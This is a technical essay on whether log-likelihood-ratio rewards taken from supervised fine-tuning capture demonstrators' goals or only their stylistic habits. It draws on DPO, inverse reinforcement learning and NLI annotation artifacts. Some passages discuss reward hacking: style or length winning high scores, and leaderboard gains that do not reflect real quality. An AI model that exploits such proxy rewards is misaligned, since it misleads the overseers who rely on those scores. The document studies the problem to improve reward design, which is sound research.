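# Do likelihood-ratio rewards learned from demonstrations track intent or style?

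## What a likelihood-ratio reward is and what it should track

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given a passage, it gives each token (a word or fragment of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, then adjust it to behave in a particular way. One standard adjustment is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect demonstrations, which pair a prompt with a response from a person or model whose behaviour they want to copy, and train the model further to make those responses more probable. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a simple example. Given a question about the capital of France, a model without fine-tuning might continue with more questions, about Germany and then Italy, while a fine-tuned model replies that the capital is Paris.

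The developers now have two models, the original and the fine-tuned one, which give the same response different probabilities. The logarithm of the ratio of the fine-tuned model's probability to the original's is positive if fine-tuning made the response more likely and negative if it made it less likely. Researchers have proposed using this number as a reward, a score that further training pushes a model to increase, on the theory that whatever fine-tuning made more probable is what the demonstrators valued. But fine-tuning also makes the demonstrators' phrasing, usual length and fondness for bullet points more probable, and the ratio doesn't distinguish these habits from their goals.

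The ratio sometimes tracks intent. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. A small model without fine-tuning spreads its probability over his year of birth and two candidate cities. The tuned version answers only with places, though it doesn't reliably identify the correct city. The ratio of the tuned model's probability to the untuned model's is therefore high for places and low for years, which matches what the user asked for. To get the correct city, Mitchell and colleagues use this ratio to reweight the probabilities of a larger untuned model, which supplies the factual knowledge.

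### Deriving the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a reward function scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation in these terms. Given "The color of the sky", the model chooses "is" and then "blue", and each choice is added to the text that the next one depends on. Everything in this set-up is known except the reward. The rules of Go define a reward, but nobody has a formula for how helpful an answer is. Sun and van der Schaar compare the problem with early work on self-driving cars, where copying human driving was easier than writing down a way to score it.

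Suppose for the moment that the reward is known. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response and $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model gives the response. A model that maximised the reward with no restraint could drift into odd text that happens to score well, so practitioners hold it near a starting point, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They do this by subtracting a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

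$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's responses. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solve this problem in a few lines. The KL divergence is itself an average over the model's own responses, the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, so both terms fit inside one expectation. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

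$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right]$$

Now define a new distribution, which takes the reference model and multiplies the probability of each response by the exponential of its reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the sum of the reweighted probabilities over all responses, so dividing by it makes them add up to one. The quantity to minimise then equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Only the KL term depends on $\pi$. It is never negative and reaches zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best model. It is the reference model reweighted towards high-reward responses, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the reweighting stronger.

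The same equation runs backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\bigl[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\bigr] + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The difference in brackets is the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. A small example shows the effect of the last term. Suppose the reference model gives response A probability 0.8 and response B probability 0.2, the rewards are 0 and 2, and $\beta = 1$. The tilted model then gives A about 0.35 and B about 0.65. The log ratios are about −0.82 and 1.18, which are the true rewards minus $\log Z \approx 0.82$. They preserve the gap of 2 between the responses but not the absolute level of the rewards. Someone who knows only the two models can therefore compare responses to one prompt, but can't safely compare scores across prompts. Losing the absolute level doesn't harm training, because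 Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards differing only by an amount fixed by the prompt have the same optimal model.

The argument so far has assumed that the model was trained by maximising a reward, but SFT maximises the probability of the demonstrations, without using a reward. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the assumption excludes no fine-tuned model, because any such model is the exact optimum for the reward $\beta \log(\pi_{\text{tuned}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) extends the point to almost any pair of models, including pairs from different developers. But if almost any pair yields a reward, the existence of one is no evidence that it matches anybody's values. Connecting the reward to the demonstrators' aims requires a further argument. The usual candidate is a proof that SFT is a form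 of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from good behaviour.

### The reward token by token

A model's probability for a whole response is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the likelihood-ratio reward, with $\beta$ set to 1 and the prompt's constant dropped, is also a sum:

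$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose that, in the earlier example about the capital of France, the demonstrators tended to open with "Sure". The table shows scores for the three-token response "Sure, Paris", using invented probabilities and leaving out the end-of-response marker.

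| Token | Reference model | Tuned model | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.02 | 0.20 | 2.30 |
| , | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Paris | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Whole response | 0.004 | 0.096 | 3.18 |

Nearly three quarters of the reward comes from "Sure". If "Lyon" replaced "Paris", and fine-tuning had cut that token's probability from 0.05 to 0.03, the log ratio of the last token would fall to −0.51 and the total to 2.26. The reward therefore correctly ranks the right answer above the wrong one when both have the same opening. But the bare answer "Paris", with a probability of 0.30 before fine-tuning and 0.45 after, scores only 0.41. A wrong answer with the demonstrators' habitual opening thus scores far higher than a right answer without it, even though fine-tuning moved every probability in a sensible direction.

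Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Imitation* that a reward made from the tuned model alone favours short responses, because log probabilities are never positive. They therefore subtract the log probability under a reference model, a checkpoint of the same model saved halfway through SFT. This cancels anything the model had fully learned by that point, including both substance and stylistic habits. Length can still affect the reward after the subtraction, because a longer response gets a higher total if the average token scores slightly above zero.

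The log ratio of a single token needs more careful interpretation than the total over a response. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that at the optimum, each token's log ratio, times $\beta$, equals the reward for that token plus the change it causes in expected future reward. A token may therefore score well because it is good in itself or because good continuations usually follow it. Over a complete response, these changes cancel except for a constant that depends only on the prompt. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) raises a related doubt about methods that fit the ratio to one correctness label per response and then use it to score unfinished responses, because training doesn't require those partial scores to be accurate.

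A log ratio can also be large for a token that both models would almost never write. A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million scores 6.9, more than double the score of the whole response in the table. Christian and colleagues had this problem when they scored every token in the vocabulary, so they weighted each log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. The problem is smaller for responses that a model has actually written, but it returns when a researcher edits a response by hand into something that neither model would produce.

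### Preference pairs and demonstrations

Two quite different kinds of data can produce the tuned model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced, the data are pairs of responses to one prompt, with a label for the one that a judge preferred. DPO assumes that the probability of preferring the chosen response $y_c$ to the rejected response $y_r$ is a logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference in their rewards. Write $s(y)$ for the log ratio of a response, $\log \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Substituting the log-ratio formula for the reward gives

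$$p(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\bigl(\beta\, s(y_c) - \beta\, s(y_r)\bigr)$$

The constant $Z(x)$ cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. Training then adjusts the model to make the recorded preferences more probable. The trained language model is also an implicit reward model, because a reward can be computed from the probabilities it assigns to a response. An explicit reward model computes the reward with a separate output layer.

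Demonstrations alone include no rejected responses, and the method is attractive because nobody has to compare responses. Li and colleagues built their reward from 100,000 prompts with one demonstrated response each. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric description of how training on preference pairs differs from training on demonstrations. DPO moves the model along the direction that separates chosen from rejected responses, while SFT moves it along the average direction of the demonstrations.

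An average direction includes everything that the demonstrations have in common. Suppose both responses in a preference pair begin with "Sure,". Those tokens cancel in the DPO formula, so the pair doesn't make the model more likely to open that way. SFT has no second response to cancel them, so each demonstration that opens with "Sure," makes the opening more probable. Sun and van der Schaar note a general version of this problem in learning from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, which contains no examples of what would have happened otherwise. A demonstration shows that a response was acceptable, but not which changes would have made it unacceptable.

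Preference pairs do not solve the problem if the chosen responses differ from the rejected ones in style as well as quality. Lambert observes that many popular preference datasets use a language model as judge, and that such judges have shown a bias towards longer responses and text resembling their own. Pairs can, however, be built so that both responses share a stylistic habit, which is not possible with demonstrations alone.

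### Intended properties and artifacts

An intended property is a feature of the demonstrations that the demonstrator meant to show and would endorse as a goal. An artifact is a regularity that the demonstrator did not mean as part of the goal. This distinction matches the one between content and style well enough for arithmetic, but not for many other tasks, because demonstrators may also intend the style. A company that trains a model to answer complaints may care about courtesy as much as accuracy. A news agency may want every summary in two sentences, and a hospital may want its discharge notes under fixed headings. A reward that ignored style in these cases would be defective.

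Researchers disagree about how to treat style. *Reward Auditor* (2025) instructs the judge to disregard tone, formatting, language and length, so that a plain paragraph and a tidy list count as equal if their content is equally good. Lambert takes nearly the opposite view, that style is closely tied to the information and that a model users find more succinct or more fun has delivered something of value. Both positions can be right for their own purposes, since ignoring tone is reasonable in a test of factual accuracy but would be perverse in a test of a model meant to comfort people.

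Whether a feature of the demonstrations is intended or an artifact therefore depends on the demonstrators' aims, which the text may not reveal. Two sets of demonstrations could contain the same short answers, one because an editor insisted on brevity and the other because the writers were in a hurry. Any method that uses only the text must treat the two sets alike. Telling them apart takes outside evidence, such as the instructions the writers received, or demonstrations of the same task from writers with different habits. Content can also be an artifact. If every worked example about percentages happens to concern shop discounts, fine-tuning may unintentionally make talk of shops more probable.

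Christian and colleagues give an example of a ratio that mixes values with formatting. They asked what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever, and computed their probability-weighted log ratio from Google's Gemma 2 2B to Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. "Freedom" ranked first, "Love" ranked second from last, and the pair of asterisks that marks bold type ranked last. Neither model was fine-tuned from the other, so the result does not concern demonstrations directly, but it shows that a log ratio can reflect differences in apparent values and in typography on a single scale.

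### Three tests

If the reward tracks intent, it should behave predictably when a researcher alters a response or trains on the score. Most of the evidence comes from three interventions.

**If a response's substance is damaged but its style is kept, the reward should fall.** Li and colleagues give an example in which a worker earns 10 dollars an hour and 1.2 times that for overtime, so the correct pay for a 45-hour week is 460 dollars. They altered the response to use 2.2 as the overtime multiplier and reach 510 dollars. The reward dropped at the wrong digit and changed little on most other tokens. This is a single example chosen to illustrate their method, but it is the right kind of test. A failure on this test needs careful interpretation, because the reward falls only if fine-tuning made the error less likely relative to the correct text. If the reference model already assigned the error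 a very low probability, the ratio can stay the same, however serious the error is.

**The reward should stay about the same when the style changes but the substance doesn't.** "Style" here has to mean manner that the demonstrators did not intend, or a reward that correctly tracks intent could fail the test. Rewording changes the probabilities, so the reward will never stay exactly the same, and the useful comparison is between the drop from a style change and the drop from damaged substance on the same prompt. In the invented example above, the reward clearly fails, because removing "Sure," lowers it by 2.77 and swapping Paris for Lyon lowers it by only 0.92.

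*RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, makes this comparison. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a language model rewrites each right and each wrong answer so that both exist in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing each style of right answer with each style of wrong answer gives nine combinations. Among nearly 40 reward models, even the best struggled to beat chance on the hard combinations, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), a study of language models as judges of research ideas, similarly separates shifts that a judge should show from shifts that indicate bias. Changes to substance or logic moved an idea by about 2.9 places in the ranking, while changes to rhetoric still moved it by about 1.9.

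A dataset can also make this test too easy or too hard if its good and bad responses already differ in style. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) checks for this in two ways. It tests whether simple classifiers trained on style alone can pick out the better response, with one classifier using the frequencies of 150 function words such as "the" and "of" and the other using measures like sentence length and punctuation. It also has a language model reword every response while preserving its meaning, then tests whether the reward models' preferences stay the same.

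**An independent measure of the goal should improve when a model is trained on the reward.** Good behaviour on a fixed set of responses is not enough, because training may find high-scoring responses that no researcher thought to write. The measure must be independent of the reward and, as far as possible, of its likely artifacts. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues had an unusually clean measure in one of their DPO experiments, where the goal was a positive film review and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. For summaries they used GPT-4 as a judge and found that its choices depended on the wording of the request. When they asked only which summary was better, GPT-4 chose DPO's over a rival method's 47% of the time. When they also asked which was more concise, the figure rose to 54%, closer to the 58% from human judges. With the simpler wording, GPT-4 had favoured longer and more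 repetitive summaries than people did. If a reward and a judge both favour length, training on the reward will raise the judge's scores whether or not the responses get better. Lambert describes something similar in models that made large gains on automatic chat leaderboards without proportionate gains in comparisons by human users, which are harder to game.

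## What theory says the ratio can recover

To connect the ratio to the demonstrators' aims, one must show that SFT searches for the reward that best explains the demonstrations, not just that a reward exists. Li and colleagues prove a version of this, and Wang and colleagues prove a related result that also covers DPO. The central algebra is correct in both, but the results depend on an assumption about how demonstrators choose what to write, which more demonstrations can't confirm.

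### SFT as inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the demonstrators do well and other behaviour does worse. In the maximum-entropy version of the problem, each candidate reward $r$ is matched with the model that maximises that reward plus the entropy $H(\pi)$, a measure of how varied the model's choices are. The learner then picks the reward that gives the demonstrators the largest advantage:

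$$\max_r \min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - H(\pi) - \psi(r)$$

The last term, $\psi$, is a regulariser, a penalty on the reward itself that can favour small or smooth rewards.

Solving this directly is slow, because every candidate reward needs its own round of reinforcement learning. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, found a way round this for simulated robots and video games. They replace the reward with a function $Q(s,a)$, which measures the immediate reward for action $a$ in situation $s$ plus the value of what can follow. In text generation, $s$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far and $a$ is the next token. Define $V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. The best model for a given $Q$ is then simply

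$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{\,Q(s,a) - V(s)}$$

and the reward is $r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s')$, where $s'$ is the text after adding the token. A language model already has this form. It computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, then exponentiates and normalises the scores to get probabilities. Its logits can therefore serve as $Q$.

Li and colleagues apply this to SFT. They use no reward penalty and give later tokens the same weight as earlier ones. For one demonstration of $H$ tokens, the objective is

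$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \bigl[\, Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1}) \,\bigr] - V(s_0)$$

Adding and subtracting $V(s_t)$ turns each term of the sum into $\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) + V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1})$. Every $V$ term except $V(s_0)$ and $V(s_H)$ then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The final $-V(s_0)$ in the objective cancels $V(s_0)$, and $V(s_H)$ is zero because nothing follows the end of the response. This leaves $\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, which is what SFT maximises.

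The equivalence is exact, but it does little to determine the reward of an individual token. That reward includes the $V$ terms, which have dropped out of the objective, so SFT doesn't constrain their values and determines only the total reward over a complete response.

The recovered reward is also the log probability under the tuned model, with no reference model subtracted. Maximising the objective that defined it, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log \pi_{\text{tuned}}] + H(\pi)$, is the same as minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{tuned}})$. The best model is therefore the tuned model itself, and training it further on this objective would not change it. Li and colleagues have practical reasons for subtracting a checkpoint's log probability, but the equivalence proof doesn't justify it theoretically.

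Wang and colleagues arrive at the ratio more directly. They argue that rewarding entropy over the whole vocabulary could damage the command of language that the base model acquired in its original training, so they replace the entropy term with a KL penalty towards that model:

$$\min_\pi \; D_f(\pi, \text{demo}) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $D_f$ is an f-divergence, one of a family of measures of how far the model's behaviour is from the demonstrators'. If we rewrite the problem as a search over rewards, its inner step is the KL-penalised problem solved earlier, so the reward is again $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus terms that cancel or stay constant over a complete response. If $D_f$ is total variation, the outer problem becomes ordinary SFT. SFT and DPO then search the same set of pairs, each a reward and the model optimal for it, but use different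 data to guide the search.

Garg and colleagues show that total variation corresponds to rewards between −½ and ½, a limit SFT does not enforce. A small $\beta$ can shrink the scaled log ratios to fit, but nothing in SFT sets $\beta$. Without the limit, even a slight mismatch with the demonstrators makes the distance infinite, so the objective requires an exact copy.

The reference model also has no influence on SFT, because its log probability is constant during training and contributes nothing to the gradient. Wang and colleagues conclude that nothing in SFT keeps the model near its starting point, and they recommend a lower learning rate to compensate. One SFT run is therefore compatible with many denominators for the reward. Dividing by the base model's probabilities gives one reward, dividing by a halfway checkpoint's gives another, and the training data don't determine which is closer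 to what the demonstrators valued.

### How habits become preferences

To infer a reward from behaviour, a researcher needs a model of how people choose. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial on the mathematics of the field, trace the usual model to research on discrete choice, which studies decisions such as how to travel across a city. A person has a default way of behaving, $\pi_0$, and departs from it when the reward justifies the cost. The result is the same reweighting formula as before, now applied to people:

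$$\pi_E(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Demonstrators who follow this formula are near-optimal in that they needn't always give the best response, but must favour better responses at exactly the rate it specifies. Zeng and colleagues point out that the model also assumes people know every option available to them. It therefore treats a demonstrator who never thought of a better answer as having considered and rejected it.

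If the base model is the default, every departure from it counts as a preference. For example, if demonstrators open with "Sure" ten times as often as the base model does, this account implies that they value that opening, because the formula has no separate term for habit.

It is easy to add one. Suppose that the demonstrators' default is their own habitual style, $\pi_{\text{habit}}$, that they pursue a goal with reward $r_{\text{goal}}$, and that the tuned model copies them perfectly. Substitution gives

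$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = r_{\text{goal}}(x,y) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{habit}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{constant}$$

The ratio contains all of the goal, plus the difference between the demonstrators' style and the reference model's. That style difference would disappear if the reference modeled how the same people write when they aren't pursuing the goal. A base model trained on a large part of the internet is a poor substitute. A checkpoint from partway through SFT is probably closer to the demonstrators' style, but using it as the reference also cancels part of the goal.

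Inverse reinforcement learning can work very well when the demonstrators fit the model. Garg and colleagues tested their method on Hopper, a simulated robot whose true reward is known, and the recovered rewards had a 0.99 correlation with the true ones. This is good evidence for the method, but an expert in a physics simulation has little room for stylistic habits. They also warn that errors in human demonstrations can carry over into what the method learns.

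### The bound on reward error

Li and colleagues also argue that the recovered reward is at least as reliable as the model it came from. Write $\rho_\pi$ for how often a model reaches each combination of text so far and next token, and $\rho_E$ for the same frequencies in the demonstrators' writing. Let $\hat r(\pi)$ be the reward that best separates the demonstrators from the model $\pi$, and let $r^*$ be the reward at the solution of the whole problem. Their theorem is

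$$\|\hat r(\pi) - r^*\| \;\le\; \frac{1}{\mu}\, \|\rho_\pi - \rho_E\|_*$$

The two norms are matching ways of measuring size. $\mu$ is the minimum curvature of the regulariser $\psi$, which is called strongly convex when $\mu$ is positive. For example, a squared penalty $\alpha r^2$ has curvature $2\alpha$. The theorem implies that if the model behaves almost like the demonstrators, the estimated reward is close to $r^*$.

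But the equivalence with SFT used no penalty at all. A flat regulariser has zero curvature, which makes $1/\mu$ infinite and the bound empty. Adding a strongly convex penalty rescues the bound at the expense of the equivalence. Garg and colleagues write out the objective for a squared penalty when the learner has only recorded demonstrations. In the notation used here, and without discounting, it is

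$$\min \; -\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}[\log \pi(a \mid s)] + \frac{1}{4\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}[\,r(s,a)^2\,]$$

The first term is the SFT loss and the second pulls the recovered rewards towards zero, so the solution generally differs from the one SFT finds. (Here $\alpha$ is in the denominator, so a larger value means a weaker penalty.) Weakening the penalty brings the objective closer to SFT but loosens the bound in the same proportion.

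A more serious problem is that the proof assumes the model matches the demonstrators exactly at the solution. The slope of the penalty at $r^*$ must then be zero, so $r^*$ minimises the penalty regardless of the demonstrations. For a squared penalty, $r^*$ is zero on every token. A model trained on that reward would maximise entropy by picking tokens at random, so it could match the demonstrators only if they also wrote at random.

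The formulas in Garg and colleagues give the same result. With their squared penalty, the reward is proportional to $1 - \rho_\pi/\rho_E$, which is zero wherever the model matches the demonstrators. The penalty normally leaves some mismatch, and the recovered reward reflects it. A penalty centred on the correct reward would avoid this problem, but writing it down requires already knowing that reward, which would make the demonstrations unnecessary. The two regularisers therefore can't both apply in any useful case. The equivalence still holds, but the error bound gives no guarantee about a reward taken from ordinary SFT.

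### The bound on harm from training

A separate result concerns what happens when a model is trained on an imperfect reward. Suppose that training raises the average total of the estimated reward $\hat r$ by $m$ per response. Li and colleagues prove that the gain in the true reward $r$ is at least

$$m - 2H\,\|r - \hat r\|_\infty$$

where $H$ is the maximum number of tokens in a response and $\|r - \hat r\|_\infty$ is the largest error on any token in any context. The proof is short. Changing the model changes how often it makes each choice, the total change over $H$ tokens is at most $2H$, and each unit of change can do no more harm than the largest error.

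The bound is correct but very loose. With 500 tokens and an error of 0.1 per token, it subtracts 100, so it guarantees improvement only if training raises the average reward by more than 0.2 per token. For comparison, the whole response "Sure, Paris" scored 3.18 in the earlier example. Li and colleagues allow responses of up to 1,024 tokens, for which the same error would subtract about 205.

A single stylistic habit can make the bound useless. If fine-tuning makes some opening word forty times as likely and the demonstrators don't care about it, the error on that token is $\log 40$, or about 3.69. Over 500 tokens the bound subtracts nearly 3,700, because it allows for every token being that wrong, even though the actual damage might be one unnecessary word. So the bound gives little reassurance about training on the ratio, but that isn't evidence that training will do harm.

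The token-by-token error between two rewards can also be large even when they give every complete response the same score. SFT doesn't determine the values of $V$, so credit can move from one token to the next without changing those scores.

### Several rewards for the same behaviour

Ng and Russell identified the basic ambiguity in 2000, in a founding paper of inverse reinforcement learning. As Zhou and Li (2023) summarise it in *PAGAR*, several rewards can be consistent with the demonstrations even with infinite data. The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour equally good. The entropy and KL terms rule out that reward, since a model with zero reward would choose at random or stay at the reference, but they don't rule out shifting credit between tokens.

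Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, and at some point in a response their logits are 2 and 0. The model gives them probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. Logits of 5 and 3 give the same probabilities, but they raise $V$ by 3, which lowers the reward for the previous token by 3 and raises the reward for the current one by 3. The two versions of the model write the same text and have the same SFT loss.

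Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) nevertheless claim in *LC-ERD* that the reward recovered from a language model's logits is unique. They accept that rewards with the same optimal behaviour can differ by a shift of this kind, but argue that the model's normalisation step determines the shift. Normalisation alone can't do so because, as the example above shows, it turns both sets of logits into the same probabilities. A particular trained network has particular logits, but another network with identical behaviour could have different ones.

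Their full claim is narrower and concerns only the smallest reward, by a chosen measure of size, that fits the data under the maximum-entropy assumption. Choosing the smallest candidate can produce a unique answer, but this is a convention, and small rewards aren't more likely to be what people meant. The argument also requires a network flexible enough to represent the right function and training that converges to the distribution of the data. Even then, the result is a reward that explains how the text came about, including every habit in it. Chen and colleagues themselves write that the raw signal "primarily measures statistical likelihood rather than deductive soundness". Their method corrects for this by sampling many solutions and keeping those whose final answers pass a check that uses information from outside the original text.

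The ambiguity about shifting credit is fairly harmless for complete responses, because once the reference model and $\beta$ are given, every shifted version ranks the responses to a prompt in the same way. A different ambiguity bears directly on intent. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour alone can't separate what people want from how they fall short of getting it, because any behaviour is compatible with many combinations of a reward and a way of pursuing it. For example, three accounts predict the same text from demonstrators who often end with a stock phrase. They might value the phrase and choose it rationally, they might value only correct answers and add the phrase out of habit, or they might even want wrong answers and be systematically bad at producing them. Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem, because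 some of the absurd combinations are about as simple as the sensible ones.

A proof that the reward is unique under the maximum-entropy assumption does not show whether the reward tracks intent or style, because that assumption implies that the demonstrators are rational and have no habits apart from those of the reference model.

The reward that best fits the demonstrations can still lead to failure. Zhou and Li construct a small example in which an agent must reach each of two locations with probability at least one half. The candidate rewards give credit for reaching one location, the other, or a mixture of the two. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning puts all the weight on one location, and the agent that maximises this reward reaches the other less than a quarter of the time. They propose training the agent to do well under a set of rewards that fit the demonstrations reasonably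 well.

### A right answer and a closing phrase

Training on a flawed reward need not fail. In an invented example, the base model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and the tuned model 90% of the time. The demonstrators liked to end their answers with a stock phrase, which the base model adds to 2% of its answers and the tuned model to 80%. In both models, the phrase is independent of whether the answer is right.

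| Response | Base model | Tuned model | Log ratio | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with phrase | 1.2% | 72% | 4.09 | 98.1% |
| Wrong, with phrase | 0.8% | 8% | 2.30 | 1.8% |
| Right, without phrase | 58.8% | 18% | −1.18 | 0.1% |
| Wrong, without phrase | 39.2% | 2% | −2.98 | under 0.01% |

As in the "Sure, Paris" example, the reward is a poor measure of individual responses, because a wrong answer with the phrase scores 2.30 and a right answer without it scores −1.18.

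The last column shows what happens if a developer uses the same reward for further training, starting from the tuned model and with a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$ for moving away from it. The general solution that Zeng and colleagues give for rewards with a KL penalty still applies, with the tuned model now as the default. Substituting the log ratio for the reward gives an amplification formula:

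$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x) \left( \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Further training moves the model in the same direction as fine-tuning, and a smaller $\lambda$ moves it further. With $\lambda = 1$, it repeats the original change in the odds. Fine-tuning raised the odds of a right answer from 1.5 to 9, a factor of 6. Another factor of 6 gives odds of 54, so the model is right about 98.2% of the time. Fine-tuning also raised the odds of the phrase from about 0.02 to 4, a factor of 196. Raising them by that factor again gives odds of 784, or a probability of about 99.9%.

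The model gets better at the goal even though the reward misranks responses, because it can be right and use the phrase in the same response, and responses that do both score highest. But the phrase accounts for about 88% of the increase in average reward, so a rising reward during training would mostly reflect the model using the phrase more often.

Zhou and Li call a reward aligned with a task if, roughly, every model with a high enough average reward succeeds at the task and every model with a low enough one fails. Models in between may do either. Suppose the task is to answer correctly at least 95% of the time. The highest possible average reward here is 4.09, and any model that averages above about 4.01 must meet the target, while any model that averages below about −1.27 must miss it. The reward is therefore aligned by this definition, even though it is a bad guide to most pairs of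 responses.

The improvement occurs only if fine-tuning moved the model in the right direction. If the demonstrators were careless about some type of question, and fine-tuning cut accuracy on it from 60% to 50%, the same further training would reduce accuracy to 40%.

It also depends on the phrase being independent of correctness. Suppose that 19 of every 20 uses of the phrase by the base model followed a correct answer, while the tuned model adds it to 80% of right and wrong answers alike. As before, correctness rises from 60% to 90% overall, and use of the phrase from 2% to 80%. But wrong answers with the phrase have become 80 times as likely, rising from 0.1% to 8%, while right answers with it have become only about 38 times as likely. The wrong answer now has the higher reward even when both contain the phrase. With $\lambda = 1$, further training lowers accuracy from 90% to about 81%.

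A weaker KL penalty would make this worse. Li and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.00001 when they trained on their reward, which corresponds to an exponent of 100,000 in the amplification formula. The optimum is then almost entirely the response with the highest ratio. That response is the right answer with the phrase under independence, but the wrong one in the second version of the example. A real training run may stop long before the optimum, so its outcome can depend as much on the learning rate and the number of steps as on the reward.

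## Unintended regularities in human-written data

How far habits distort a likelihood ratio depends on how strong they are in real data. Researchers have measured them most thoroughly in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). Each example is labeled entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it can't be, and neutral if it might be. To build SNLI, a widely used dataset, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. MultiNLI was built the same way with text from several genres. The workers were in effect writing demonstrations, since each had a prompt (the premise) and a goal (the label) and wrote a sentence to meet it.

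### Telltale words

A hypothesis alone shouldn't reveal its label, because the same sentence can follow from one premise and contradict another. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the same baseline.

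The workers had settled on quick ways to write each kind of sentence. To contradict a caption, they wrote "nobody" or "no", or described somebody as sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. For entailment, they made the caption vaguer, so that a dog became an animal and a beach became "outdoors". For neutral sentences, they added a purpose or a cause, which made the sentences longer. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were neutral. Some of these habits probably came from the instructions, which used two dogs running through a field as an example. They gave "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed sentence and one about puppies running "to catch a stick" as the neutral sentence.

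Every example can be correct even when the set has these regularities, because the fault, as Gururangan and colleagues stress, is in the distribution of the examples. A reviewer could therefore approve every demonstration in a set and still let a strong artifact through. Deleting the suspicious examples doesn't reliably help. If a developer removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word then indicates one of the other two labels.

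Later studies have found the same patterns. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that every hypothesis containing "nobody is" was labeled contradiction. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) also found artifacts in hypotheses written by language models instead of crowd workers. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI. This suggests that the models share artifacts, in which case mixing demonstrations from several models might not average them out.

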